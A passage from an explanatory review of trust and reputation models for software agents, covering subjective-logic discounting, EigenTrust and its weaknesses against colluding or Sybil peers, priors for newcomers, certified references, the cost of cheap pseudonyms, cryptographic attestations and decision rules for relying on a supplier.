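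Their replacement rule multiplies the witness's evidence counts by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the truster trusts the witness. If the factor is the buyer's belief in the witness, 0.7, the eight deliveries count as 5.6 whether the witness reports them together or one at a time. The replacement rule also responds properly to new evidence. In a test network of seven agents, Škorić and colleagues raised the number of bad outcomes at the end of the chain from 90 to 900. The bad evidence that reached the start grew from 37 to 375 under their rule, but only from 0.28 to 0.32 under the standard one.

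An advantage of the standard operator is that it limits the effect of invented evidence. If the buyer's belief in a witness is 0.7, that witness's report can never count as more than 4.7 deliveries, however many it claims. With the replacement, 5,000 invented deliveries would count as 3,500. Škorić and colleagues left attacks of this kind to later work.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Chains cause more problems when they meet, because the same evidence can reach the buyer by several paths. Jøsang and colleagues show how much this can inflate an opinion.

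Their numerical example starts with one agent whose opinion is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), equivalent to eight outcomes. It tells six other agents, each of which also listens to those before it, combines everything it has heard and passes on the result. All the agents trust each other's recommendations equally. The last agent should have an opinion of (0.49, 0.07, 0.44), because there is only one source. Instead it gets (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), equivalent to about thirteen outcomes, although the source has seen only eight. The exaggeration grows further if the opinions can travel back to the source.

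If witnesses share only first-hand experience, an agent in the middle of a chain can pass on the original report unchanged, with its source, so the buyer can recognise duplicates. This works only if agents are willing to name their sources.

If the buyer can see the whole network, it can remove links until no link appears in more than one path. Jøsang and Bhuiyan compared removing the least certain path with keeping every link but dividing its evidence among the paths that use it. In their example, the best division gave an uncertainty of 0.105, the same as removing the path. They conclude that the discarded information was irrelevant, but one small network in which every link had the same strength is weak evidence for this, and they acknowledge that other values need testing. Neither method works if the network contains loops, unless the buyer breaks them first.

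Škorić and colleagues define double counting more narrowly, as adding up pieces of evidence that depend on each other. If one middleman passes on reports from two customers of D, the buyer may add them because they describe different deliveries. The standard operator double counts here because it mixes some of the evidence about the middleman into each result. Their operator uses trust in the middleman only to weight each report, so it can handle shared links and loops without discarding anything. However, if the middleman is dishonest, both reports will be false, and a buyer that treats them as independent will be too confident.

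They tested their method on records from Tribler, a file-sharing program, with 10,364 nodes grouped into 200 clusters. The calculation settled after 47 rounds, or 24 with a more generous weighting. A similar calculation with the standard operator still had not settled after 1,000 rounds.

### EigenTrust

EigenTrust computes one global score for each member of a network, or peer, from the experience of all peers, instead of tracing paths between them. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers answer requests with fake or damaged files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

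Each peer first calculates a local score for every other peer by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones. It then replaces negative scores with zero and divides each score by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. If the buyer did this with its suppliers, B's local score would be 7 − 1 = 6 and C's would be 70 − 10 = 60. Dividing by the total of 66 would give B 0.09 of the buyer's trust and C 0.91.

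Normalisation limits how much a malicious peer can inflate its friends' scores, because a peer that invents 5,000 good downloads still has only one unit of trust to distribute.

The algorithm then averages these local scores, giving more weight to peers that others trust:

new score of k = sum over all peers j of (current score of j × share of j's trust that goes to k)

After one round, a peer's score reflects how much other peers trust it. After two, it also reflects how much those peers are trusted, and so on. The scores normally settle on the same values whatever the starting point. These values form the principal left eigenvector of the matrix of local scores, which gives the algorithm its name. A peer's global score is also the share of time a program would spend at that peer on a random walk through the network, choosing each step in proportion to local trust.

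For example, in a network of three peers, A, B and C (not the suppliers in the running example), A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. B gives 0.5 each to A and C, and C gives all its trust to A.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.293 | 0.273 |
| Long run | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

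B finishes ahead of C, although only A trusts it, because A has the highest score and gives B most of its trust.

Suppose two more peers, D and E, trust only each other, and C moves a tenth of its trust from A to D. In every round, some of the total score flows to D, and none returns to A, B or C. The combined score of A, B and C halves about every 27 rounds, so in the long run D and E hold all of it, even though only one honest peer made a small mistake.

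To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues return part of the total score in every round to a few peers that the designers already trust:

new score = (1 − a) × weighted average + a × restart share

The restart shares add up to 1 across the pre-trusted peers and are zero for everyone else. If a is 0.2 and A is the only pre-trusted peer, the scores settle at 0.450 for A, 0.288 for B and 0.187 for C. D and E together hold about 7.5 per cent of the total trust, because 1.5 per cent flows to them in each round and stays for five rounds on average before the restart removes it. If a were 0.1, it would stay for ten rounds on average, and D and E would hold 17 per cent.

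Peers can compute trust scores without a central server. A hash function assigns several other peers to compute each peer's score, and anyone who wants that score asks them and uses the majority answer. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

### EigenTrust against malicious groups

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks of 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. Good peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5 per cent of the time. When 40 per cent of all peers were malicious and gave trust only to each other, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad if peers chose sources at random, compared with about 10 per cent if they used EigenTrust. The figures were almost the same when the malicious peers did not coordinate. Without pre-trusted peers, however, coordination greatly raised the malicious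 peers' scores.

This is a large improvement over having no reputation system. But a peer that merely remembered who had cheated it would also do better than one choosing at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the global score adds to direct experience.

In a network of 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the malicious peers did the most damage when they supplied good files half the time, which made 28 per cent of all downloads bad.

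Malicious peers needed to supply even fewer good files when they divided the work. Some acted as spies, supplying only good files and giving all their trust to partners that supplied only bad ones. The group could then spread 5,000 bad files while supplying about 400 good ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each peer mixed good and bad. This attack works because EigenTrust uses the same score for functional and referral trust. A separate rating for honest reporting, like Buchegger and Le Boudec's, would address this directly.

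The simulations also assume that the peers compute the scores correctly. Majority votes are meant to safeguard this, but a group making up more than 40 per cent of the network could influence them. The good results with up to 70 per cent malicious peers therefore depend on a safeguard that would probably have failed at that level. One party could control that many peers by creating fake (Sybil) identities, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to create. They also say that EigenTrust does not deal with a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads, because the peer's score would stay high.

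### Who chooses the pre-trusted peers?

The restart protects the network only if the designers pre-trust honest peers. If they had pre-trusted D instead of A in the example, D and E would end up with the whole score, leaving the honest peers with none. Pre-trust also limits how far a peer can be demoted. With a restart weight of 0.2, A's score can't fall below 0.2 even if every other peer stops trusting it.

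Kamvar and colleagues call these peers essential and recommend choosing very few, such as the network's designers, who have little reason to wreck it. They leave other ways of choosing them to later research. Later critiques, including *Reputation Aggregation in Peer-to-Peer Network Using Differential Gossip Algorithm* (2012) and *Web3Recommend* (2023), return to this point. The need for such peers is a serious limitation in an open market, where suppliers and buyers may not agree on a party to trust. It matters less in a network run by one firm, but that firm could often keep the scores itself.

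### What normalisation throws away

Dividing by the total hides how much evidence a peer has. The buyer's scores of 0.09 for B and 0.91 for C come from 88 deliveries, but a customer with one good delivery from B and ten from C would get the same scores. A customer whose only dealing was one good delivery from D would give D all its trust. The local scores also favour suppliers that make more deliveries, so C gets ten times as much trust as B for the same success rate.

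Replacing negative scores with zero loses information too. A supplier with two good deliveries and nine bad ones gets the same local score as a stranger. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the scores are only relative, so two peers with equal scores may both be excellent or both mediocre. Because all the scores add up to 1, one peer's score can rise only if another's falls, and the average score in a network of 1,000 peers is 0.001 however honest they are. A buyer can use the scores to rank suppliers, but not to work out the chance that a delivery will arrive.

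*Absolute Trust* (2016) proposes a global score that stays on the same scale as the ratings behind it. A peer's score is the average of the ratings from the peers it has served, weighted by the raters' own global scores. The score therefore always lies between the lowest and highest of those ratings. For example, if every rating is between 0.8 and 0.9, so is the score. However, the average doesn't measure how much confidence the score deserves.

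Škorić and colleagues show that treating a missing link as a neutral rating of 0.5 can be misleading. They tested a model related to EigenTrust that does this, using a sparse seven-agent network in which every link had 10,000 good outcomes and no bad ones. The model's final score was 0.501, because the many missing links outweighed the perfect ones. Their own method, which tracks amounts of evidence, gave a belief of 0.9998.

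### Global and personal scores

A global score is also less useful when agents want different things. If most of a supplier's customers buy bolts, its score mainly reflects bolts, which is little help to a buyer that needs castings. A supplier can also treat one customer badly while the rest of the network continues to praise it.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer blend the global score with its own normalised local score:

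personal score = d × global score + (1 − d) × local score

In the three-peer example, A gives B a local score of 0.8, while B's global score is 0.333. If d is 0.5, A's personal score for B is 0.57. The differential gossip algorithm combines a peer's own experience and the global score with reports from neighbours it trusts.

A truster can also make the calculation personal by placing the restart weight on itself. It then needs no pre-trusted peers, and its scores depend mostly on agents close to it in the network. In the five-peer example, with a restart weight of 0.2, D and E hold 7.5 per cent when A does the calculation for itself and 13.4 per cent when C does, because C is the one that trusted D. Agents that make a mistake therefore bear more of the consequences, which seems fairer than spreading them over the network. However, this method requires a separate calculation for every truster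 instead of one for everybody.

Personal scores need not differ much in practice. The method of Škorić and colleagues produces a separate opinion for every pair of agents, yet most users in the Tribler data ended up with about the same amount of evidence about any given user. The exceptions were users with very few interactions, who had almost no evidence about anyone. Personal scores are least useful to newcomers, who most need help but have no trusted neighbours to start from. *A Tunable Mechanism for Identifying Trusted Nodes in Large Scale Distributed Networks* (2012) therefore uses the personal scores to derive a global measure, the share of agents whose normalised trust in a given agent exceeds a threshold. A newcomer can use this measure to decide whom to trust first, then switch to personal scores once it has some experience.

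## What can an agent do when it has almost no history with a peer?

Reports, networks and global scores all depend on someone having already dealt with the trustee. If supplier D has just opened for business, nobody has, and everyone's record of D will be short for some time.

### How much does a short record prove?

Suppose D's first ten deliveries to the buyer are all good. With a uniform prior, the probability that D's true success rate is below x, after n good deliveries and no bad ones, is

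x^(n + 1)

For x = 0.9 and n = 10, this is 0.9^11, or 0.31. So even after ten flawless deliveries, there is a 31 per cent chance that D fails more than one order in ten. The table shows how many deliveries the buyer must see before the chance that D falls short of a given success rate drops below 5 per cent.

| Success rate the buyer wants | Deliveries needed if all are good | Deliveries needed if one is bad |
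|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 298 | 472 |
| 0.999 | 2,994 | 4,741 |

A buyer that forgets old evidence may never become confident that D is reliable. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the total evidence never exceeds the equivalent of ten deliveries, so the chance that D's success rate is below 0.9 never falls below 31 per cent, however many perfect deliveries D makes.

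The last row matters most when failures are rare but expensive. Suppose a supplier ships a contaminated batch once in every 1,000 orders. Each contaminated batch costs the buyer $100,000, and the buyer earns $50 on every other order. The contaminated batches cost $100 per order on average, so the buyer should not deal with this supplier. But a buyer that places 100 orders has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A supplier that never ships a contaminated batch would produce the same record, so the record hardly helps the buyer tell the two apart.

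After 100 good deliveries, the beta score implies a failure rate of about one in a hundred. The buyer has seen no failures, so that figure comes from the imaginary bad delivery in the prior. Other customers' reports could add data on thousands more deliveries, if the supplier treats everyone alike and has not changed since. Otherwise, the buyer can learn little about rare, costly failures from a track record and has to protect itself in some other way, such as inspection or insurance.

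### Learning a prior from other suppliers

A buyer that has dealt with many suppliers can use their records to choose a better prior than the uniform one. It takes the beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as their success rates, fitting it as TRAVOS does when it adjusts a report. If the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.09, the prior is roughly Beta(9, 1), which is equivalent to adding eight good deliveries to the uniform prior. With this prior, D needs 20 flawless deliveries instead of 28 to bring the chance that its success rate is below 0.9 under 5 per cent.

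The learned prior also changes the ranking of the three suppliers. D scores 0.90 without having delivered anything, while B scores 16/18, or 0.89, and C scores 79/90, or 0.88. This ranking is reasonable if D is a typical supplier, because B and C have each done slightly worse than average.

But D may not be typical. The buyer chose its past suppliers because they looked promising, and a supplier may be looking for new customers because it has lost its old ones. The buyer would be safer learning the prior only from suppliers that were strangers when it first ordered from them. Short records also exaggerate the variance, since a supplier with one delivery has a success rate of either 0 or 1.

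The shape of the prior matters as well as its mean. If half of all suppliers nearly always deliver and half nearly always fail, a prior such as Beta(0.1, 0.1) fits them better than the uniform one, and a single small order is very informative. Both priors give a stranger a score of 0.50, but one good delivery raises the score to 0.92 under Beta(0.1, 0.1) and only to 0.67 under the uniform prior.

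### Stereotypes

A buyer can do better than using the same prior for every supplier if it can see something about D that distinguishes good suppliers from bad ones. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) have the truster use regression to learn how the visible features of past partners relate to their performance. The truster then uses the prediction for a stranger as the base rate in subjective logic.

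Suppose the buyer has found that suppliers that make their own parts deliver 92 per cent of the time, while those that resell other firms' parts deliver 60 per cent of the time. If D is a reseller, its score starts at 0.60. The stereotype matters less as evidence arrives. After seven good deliveries and one bad one, a reseller would score 0.82 and a manufacturer 0.88. With a record as long as C's, the difference would be less than 0.01.

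Burnett and colleagues showed that stereotypes can complement existing trust models and increase a truster's confidence in its evaluations when direct experience and reports are both scarce. Agents can also share stereotypes, which gives newcomers to the market a starting point. They can also use stereotypes to detect bias in other agents' reports. For example, if a witness's reports are harsh only about suppliers from one region, the buyer may suspect that the witness is judging the region rather than each supplier.

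The buyer may have learned its stereotype from very few cases. If it has dealt with three resellers and one of them went bankrupt, the 60 per cent could be mostly bad luck. The buyer would correct a wrong stereotype if it kept ordering from resellers, but a low score discourages it from doing so. Trying unknown suppliers to learn about them would help, at some cost.

A dishonest supplier can also imitate a feature that buyers reward. Suppose twenty suppliers with a quality badge deliver 95 per cent of the time. If ten cheats that deliver 10 per cent of the time copy the badge, the average for suppliers with the badge falls to 67 per cent, and an honest newcomer with the badge starts with that lower estimate. A feature is therefore most useful when it is hard to fake. Ten years of owning a factory is better evidence than a well-written description, which any language-model agent can produce.

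### Rules based on roles

An agent's owner may already know something useful about a peer and can write it down. *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, 2006) fully develops the trust model FIRE, which lets the owner write rules about the roles of the two agents. Each rule gives an expected rating between −1 and 1 and a level of influence between 0 and 1. One example rule gives an ordinary seller a quality rating of −0.2, meaning slightly lower quality than agreed, with an influence of 0.3. Another gives an agent with the same owner an honesty rating of 1, meaning complete honesty, with an influence of 1.

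FIRE averages the rules that apply, weighted by their influence. If D were a government seller, a third rule would apply, with a rating of 0 and an influence of 0.8. The average would be −0.05, much closer to the rating from the rule that the owner holds more firmly. Rules that contradict each other lower FIRE's measure of reliability, so their average has less effect on the overall score.

These rules need no data, so they work from the first encounter, but they are only as good as the owner's knowledge. Huynh left them out of the experiments because they depend so much on the application. The buyer also has to verify the other agent's role. A certificate can verify ownership, but an agent with the same owner may still be faulty or under an attacker's control.

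### References that the trustee carries

If D has had a few customers, it can show the buyer their ratings. *Certified reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) developed this idea for dealing with strangers, and it became the fourth source of information in FIRE. After each deal, the supplier asks its customer for a digitally signed rating, which the supplier can't alter. The supplier stores its best ratings and shows them to anyone who asks, so the buyer doesn't have to search for witnesses.

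Huynh tested these references in a simulated market where each interaction was worth between −10 and 10 to the customer. The table compares customers that used only their own experience and witness reports with customers that also used references.

| Average gain in interaction number | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience and witness reports | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| The same, plus references | 0.71 | 2.94 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

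References helped most at the start. Customers that used them came close to their long-run average of about 6 within eight interactions. A simulation that combined direct experience with references also ran about fifteen times faster than one that combined it with witness reports, because customers didn't have to look for witnesses.

References probably worked so well, even though suppliers showed only the good ones, because the simulated suppliers differed greatly from each other and most performed fairly consistently. A bad supplier's best ratings were therefore still worse than a good supplier's. This no longer holds when each delivery is rated only good or bad, as in the buyer's log. B could show seven good references, but a supplier that fails half the time could also show seven after about fourteen deliveries. To tell them apart, the buyer would need to know how many references each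 supplier had left out.

Customers may also exaggerate. In a second set of experiments, Huynh let each customer collude with up to four suppliers by giving them inflated references. To resist this, a truster compares each reference with the performance it then receives. On the scale from −1 to 1, the credibility of the customer that wrote the reference is

1 − difference, if the difference is below 0.5, and −1 otherwise

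The truster averages these credibility values, giving more weight to recent ones, and ignores references from any customer whose average is zero or below. Performance stayed close to its level in an honest market as long as fewer than half of the customers colluded. Mild exaggeration was harder to detect than gross exaggeration. For example, a customer that always inflates its ratings by 0.4 gets a credibility of 0.6, so the truster keeps using its references.

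The buyer can check a customer's credibility only after acting on one of its references, so it has to assume a value for customers it doesn't know. Huynh used 0.5 in these experiments. A value of 0 would exclude every unknown customer's reference, and a value of 1 would accept them all. The buyer still has to decide how far to trust a stranger, now D's customer rather than D, and D might have invented that customer.

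### The cost of free identities

A supplier with no record may be new, or it may have changed its name to escape a bad record, which is known as whitewashing. A supplier gains from whitewashing whenever strangers score higher than it does. Under the uniform prior, strangers score 0.50, so a supplier gains once it has more bad deliveries than good ones. The earlier learned prior gives strangers 0.90, so even B and C would gain by changing their names. A high prior that is accurate today can therefore become inaccurate, because it encourages suppliers with lower scores to return as strangers.

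Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a community loses from this. In their model, members of a large population play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs each round. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the whole history of every name.

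If players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and nobody gains by cheating. If they can change names at will, a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer with a clean record. In theory, the players could deter this by agreeing to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but a single mistake, such as a mistyped key, would then end all cooperation.

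The workable solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats it with probability q. Cheating a cooperative partner gains an established player 1. If it then returns under a new name, it pays dues itself and loses the chance to collect them from others. In a large population with few mistakes, this deters cheating if

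(1 − α) × (2 − α) × q ≥ 1

The factor 1 − α is the chance that the player is still in the game next round. If a tenth of the players leave each round, q has to be about 0.58. Every time a newcomer pays, it loses 2 and the established player gains 1, so the pair loses 1 between them. The average payoff per round is

1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

which is 0.95 for α = 0.1, compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is small when players stay for a long time, but with α = 0.25 it rises to 14 per cent. Free names would therefore be more costly in a market of agents that exist only for a few deals.

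Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be enough better off than newcomers that cheating and then returning as a newcomer is unprofitable. Transferring value from newcomers to established players creates this difference with the least waste. Making newcomers start with small deals is less efficient because it destroys value.

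Newcomers face this disadvantage even if they are honest. Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick note that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and that newcomers who trade cards for the game *Magic* have to send theirs first.

The proof assumes that nobody can tell a real newcomer from a returning cheat. If D has a feature that a returning cheat couldn't easily fake, the buyer can treat D better than other strangers without rewarding whitewashing.

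### Making an identity expensive or impossible to replace

An entry fee for each new name would have the same effect as dues, and others could fully trust newcomers from the start. If the operator shares the fees among the players, nothing is wasted on average. But some players may then stay only to collect their share, and those who expect to leave soon won't recover the fee.

If the operator keeps the fees, it is hard to set one that works for everyone, because money matters more to some players than to others. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to the poor as to the rich. With α = 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average and earns about 10, so a poor player won't pay a fee of more than 10. But a rich player gains 1 by cheating and values 100 units of money at only 1, so the fee has to exceed 100 to deter them. The best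 fee will often exclude some honest players and still fail to deter the richest cheats.

A deposit costs an honest supplier less, because the supplier gets it back. If D deposits $1,000 for a year and could have earned 5 per cent on the money, it loses $50, whereas a cheat loses the whole $1,000. In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, deposits greatly reduced misdescribed sales among language-model agents. But D has to have the $1,000, and somebody has to decide whether D forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees because strangers on the internet often distrust any central authority that could make this decision. That objection seems weaker for late deliveries, where a carrier's records can settle most disputes, than for disagreements about quality.

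Friedman and Resnick also propose an identifier that its owner can't replace. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one such identifier for each community, such as one marketplace or a set of related forums. Anyone can still use ordinary names, but other members treat those names with suspicion. In their model, these identifiers restore almost full cooperation without excluding the poor.

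An intermediary can limit each person to one identifier without learning which identifier is whose. Friedman and Resnick describe doing this with a blind signature, which they compare to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it inside the envelope, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant can then show to others. The intermediary could still link a person to an identifier by watching which one appears just after an application, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

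The scheme depends on knowing that each applicant is one person. Ford and Strauss, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agree that the problem is disposable identities, not anonymity. They propose giving each person one online identity at in-person gatherings. Software agents can't attend, and one person can run thousands of them, so the identity would have to belong to the agent's owner. That would probably stop an individual, but a determined owner could set up another company.

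A permanent identity also makes it harder to recover from past mistakes. If D's owner replaces faulty software, D still keeps its bad record until its customers forget it. For suppliers that can afford one, a deposit seems a better remedy because it lets them start again and makes them pay for any new fraud.

### Proving claims when there is no record

All these methods are attempts to predict D's behaviour from who it is, what it resembles or what it stands to lose. The buyer could also ask D to prove particular facts about itself. This is the aim of the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre whose partners include the University of Cambridge. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) introduced the centre, which started with £2.4 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public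 funding body.

CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a situation much like the buyer's. A manufacturer's agent wants a component from a supplier it has never dealt with. The supplier's agent claims that the supplier meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the supplier's records are confidential. Human auditors could check them, but they are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate with many suppliers.

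The centre hypothesises that cryptography can replace much of this work. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, D could prove that its bank balance exceeds a certain amount without disclosing the balance. The proof must start from genuine data, so CCTI also plans attestations that bind each piece of data to its source. Here, the bank could sign the balance.

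Kleppmann objects that cryptography can prove only how one number relates to another. A proof about D's factory therefore depends on whatever produced the numbers. If a sensor signs a furnace's temperature reading, the buyer can verify that nobody changed the reading afterwards, but not that the sensor was in the right furnace. CCTI is meant to remove the need for trusted intermediaries, but the buyer would still have to trust the sensor and whoever installed it.

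The buyer also wants to know things that D can't prove. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish between an agent's ability and its will. D may prove that it is able to make the delivery by showing that it has the right machines, enough money and a process that produced good parts last month. But it may still give priority to another customer or send its worst parts to a buyer that seems unlikely to complain.

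Proofs about software have a similar limit. ARIA lists proofs of computation among the techniques that are becoming practical. Such a proof could show that a particular program produced D's offer, but not how the program will respond to a new situation or whether D's owner will still be using it when the order is due.

ARIA also lists cryptographic commitments to specific actions, which come closer to controlling future conduct. They could work well for actions that happen entirely within a computer system, such as releasing a payment when a condition is met. They can't ensure that a lorry arrives, but they could make D lose a deposit if it doesn't.

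A proven fact therefore works much like a feature in a stereotype, except that a cheat can't simply claim it. If D proves that it is financially stable, the buyer still needs to know how often financially stable suppliers deliver, and that takes a record of other suppliers. The centre has published a hypothesis but no results yet. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the programme that funds it, plans a physical test site in Britain where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments and sell real products. Deliveries there could provide a record of how often suppliers with proven claims keep their agreements.

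## When should an agent rely on a peer, and when should it seek more evidence?

A trust score alone is not enough for the buyer to decide whether to place an order. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir note that some models produce degrees of trust without specifying how to use them. The buyer also has to consider how much it would gain from a good delivery and lose from a bad one.

### The reliance threshold

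Suppose a good delivery earns the buyer 10 and a bad one costs it 90, because a faulty part stops the production line. If p is the probability of a good delivery, an order earns on average

10 × p − 90 × (1 − p) = 100 × p − 90

This is positive only if p is above 0.9. In general, a risk-neutral truster, which cares only about its average payoff, should rely on a trustee if

p > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

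None of the three suppliers reaches the 0.9 threshold. On average, an order from C loses 3.4, one from B loses 10 and one from D loses 40. A buyer that picks the highest score would order from C and lose money, so it would do better not to order at all. If going without the part would cost it 5, C would be the best option. If a bad delivery cost only 30, the threshold would fall to 0.75, and both B and C would pass.

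This calculation does not include the buyer's confidence in the score. A supplier with 79 good deliveries and 19 bad ones has the same score as B, 0.80, so a single order from either loses 10 on average, even though the buyer knows far more about one supplier than the other.

Confidence in a score matters when the buyer can use what it learns from another order. Suppose a good delivery earns 10 and a bad one costs 15, so the threshold for ordering is 0.6. D scores 0.50, and so does a supplier with 100 good deliveries and 100 bad ones. A trial order from either loses 2.5 on average. A good delivery would raise the experienced supplier's score only to 0.502, so the buyer still wouldn't use it, and the trial would bring no later benefit to offset the average loss. A good delivery from D would raise its score to 0.67, and each further order should then earn about 1.7, or 16.7 on average over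 ten orders. D has an even chance of delivering well on the trial, so the expected gain from later orders is 8.3, well above the trial's average loss of 2.5.

Asking a witness is likewise worthwhile only if the answer could change the buyer's decision. With the original stakes, a report on D that still counted as nine good deliveries after discounting would lift D above 0.9. A report on C would have to count as 29.

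### Trying an unfamiliar supplier

A buyer that always orders from the top scorer, C, may never try D. If D would deliver 99 per cent of the time, the buyer gives up about 3.1 per order at the lower stakes for as long as it orders only from C.

Thompson sampling is one simple remedy. For each order, the buyer draws a random success rate from each supplier's beta distribution and chooses the supplier with the highest draw. C's distribution is narrow, so its draws are all close to 0.87. D's is flat, so its draws can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and are occasionally the highest. At first, the buyer chooses C 57 per cent of the time, B 31 per cent and D 11 per cent. D's share rises to 21 per cent if its first delivery is good and drops to 1.5 per cent if it is bad. The buyer therefore explores less as it learns more, without needing a separate rule for when to stop exploring.

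Thompson sampling also spreads orders among suppliers. According to Yu and colleagues, one of the field's simplifying assumptions is that a trustee can serve any number of requests without its quality suffering. If that is false and every buyer picks the highest-scoring supplier, that supplier may become overloaded.

But the draws don't depend on the stakes. If a bad delivery costs 90, a buyer that samples loses 9.6 on average on its first order, compared with 3.4 if it chooses C and nothing if it doesn't order. It also explores just as readily on its last order, when it can no longer use what it learns. The buyer could limit its losses by trying D on a small order first, although a supplier may behave well on small orders so that it can cheat on a large one.

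Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*, formulated the optimal Bayesian solution to this trade-off for agents that deal with each other repeatedly. Because it takes too much computation, they also developed an approximate learning algorithm.

### The ART Testbed competitions

Researchers built the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed to compare trust models in the same game, and ran international competitions on it in 2006, 2007 and 2008. Each agent is an art appraiser whose clients pay $100 per valuation. The paintings come from ten eras, and each agent has more expertise in some than in others. An agent can buy another agent's opinion of a painting for $10. For $1, it can buy a report on how reliable a third agent is, which the game calls reputation. The seller may lie in either case. Agents with more accurate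 valuations get more clients in the next round, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, describe the agent that won in 2006 against 16 other entries. IAM made an average profit of $131,583 in the final, 28 per cent more than the runner-up. Its designers worked out how accuracy depends on spending. The typical error of an appraisal, as a fraction of the painting's value, is

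s + 0.5 ÷ C

where s measures the appraiser's lack of expertise and C is the number of dollars it spends. At $4 the second term is already down to 0.125, so further spending helps little. A second opinion can help much more, since averaging two independent and equally accurate opinions halves the variance of the error. IAM therefore spent $4 on its own appraisal, then bought opinions from the most accurate agents first, stopping when another would reduce the expected variance by less than 15 per cent.

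IAM also paid for evidence about the other agents. If it put the probability that an agent was cheating above 0.6, it ignored that agent's opinions but kept buying them to test its suspicion. Above 0.95, it stopped dealing with the agent.

Buying reputation information was not worth the cost. IAM bought none, and the only finalist to buy any spent about 1 per cent of its costs on it. Teacy and colleagues give two reasons. With only five agents in a game, each could soon judge the others from its own dealings. The rules also defined a reputation value only as a number between 0 and 1, so a buyer couldn't be sure what a seller meant by 0.7. Tsekourakis and Symeonidis, in *Dealing with Trust and Reputation in Unreliable Multi-agent Trading Environments*, likewise found that reputations an agent computed from its own dealings worked better than those it bought. Bought reputations may still be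 useful in a large market, where a buyer will never deal with most of the suppliers.

The final scores in 2006 also depended on how the testbed handled payments. All five finalists had sent more opinions than they were paid for. Teacy and colleagues calculated that if every opinion had been paid for, IAM's lead would have shrunk from 28 to 4 per cent, and Joey, which they list last, would have come third. They stress that this does not make the official scores wrong, since some opinions may have been unsolicited.

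### Planning questions and purchases together

IAM used separate rules to decide what to buy and whom to believe. *A POMDP Based Approach to Optimally Select Sellers in Electronic Marketplaces* (Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang, 2014) instead treats every question and purchase as a step in a single plan. Its model, the SALE POMDP, is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when an agent can't see the true state of the world. The hidden state is each seller's quality and each witness's honesty. The buyer assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer. At each step it can ask a witness about a seller or another witness, buy, or decline to buy. It chooses the action with the highest expected total payoff, including the value of what it would learn.

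The probabilities in their example show why a buyer can benefit from checking a witness first. A high-quality seller satisfies the buyer 80 per cent of the time and a low-quality one 20 per cent. An honest witness describes a seller correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an adversarial one 20 per cent. Suppose half of all sellers are of high quality, a satisfactory purchase earns 100, an unsatisfactory one costs 100, and declining costs nothing. An answer from a witness known to be honest is then worth 24, so the buyer should be willing to pay 10 for it. If the witness is as likely to be adversarial as honest, the answer is worth only 3. The buyer may therefore gain by first paying a small amount for a question that helps tell the two kinds of witness apart.

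Asking witnesses about each other provides limited evidence, though. In the example, a buyer has one seller and two witnesses, and asks the witnesses about each other four times. Even if every answer is "trustworthy", the probability that both are honest is only about 60 per cent, because two adversarial witnesses would usually vouch for each other too. One witness then calls the seller good, which raises the probability that the seller is of high quality from 50 to 63 per cent, and the buyer orders. The purchase has about a 58 per cent chance of succeeding, which is enough when the possible gain equals the possible loss, but far too low for a buyer that needs 90 per cent.

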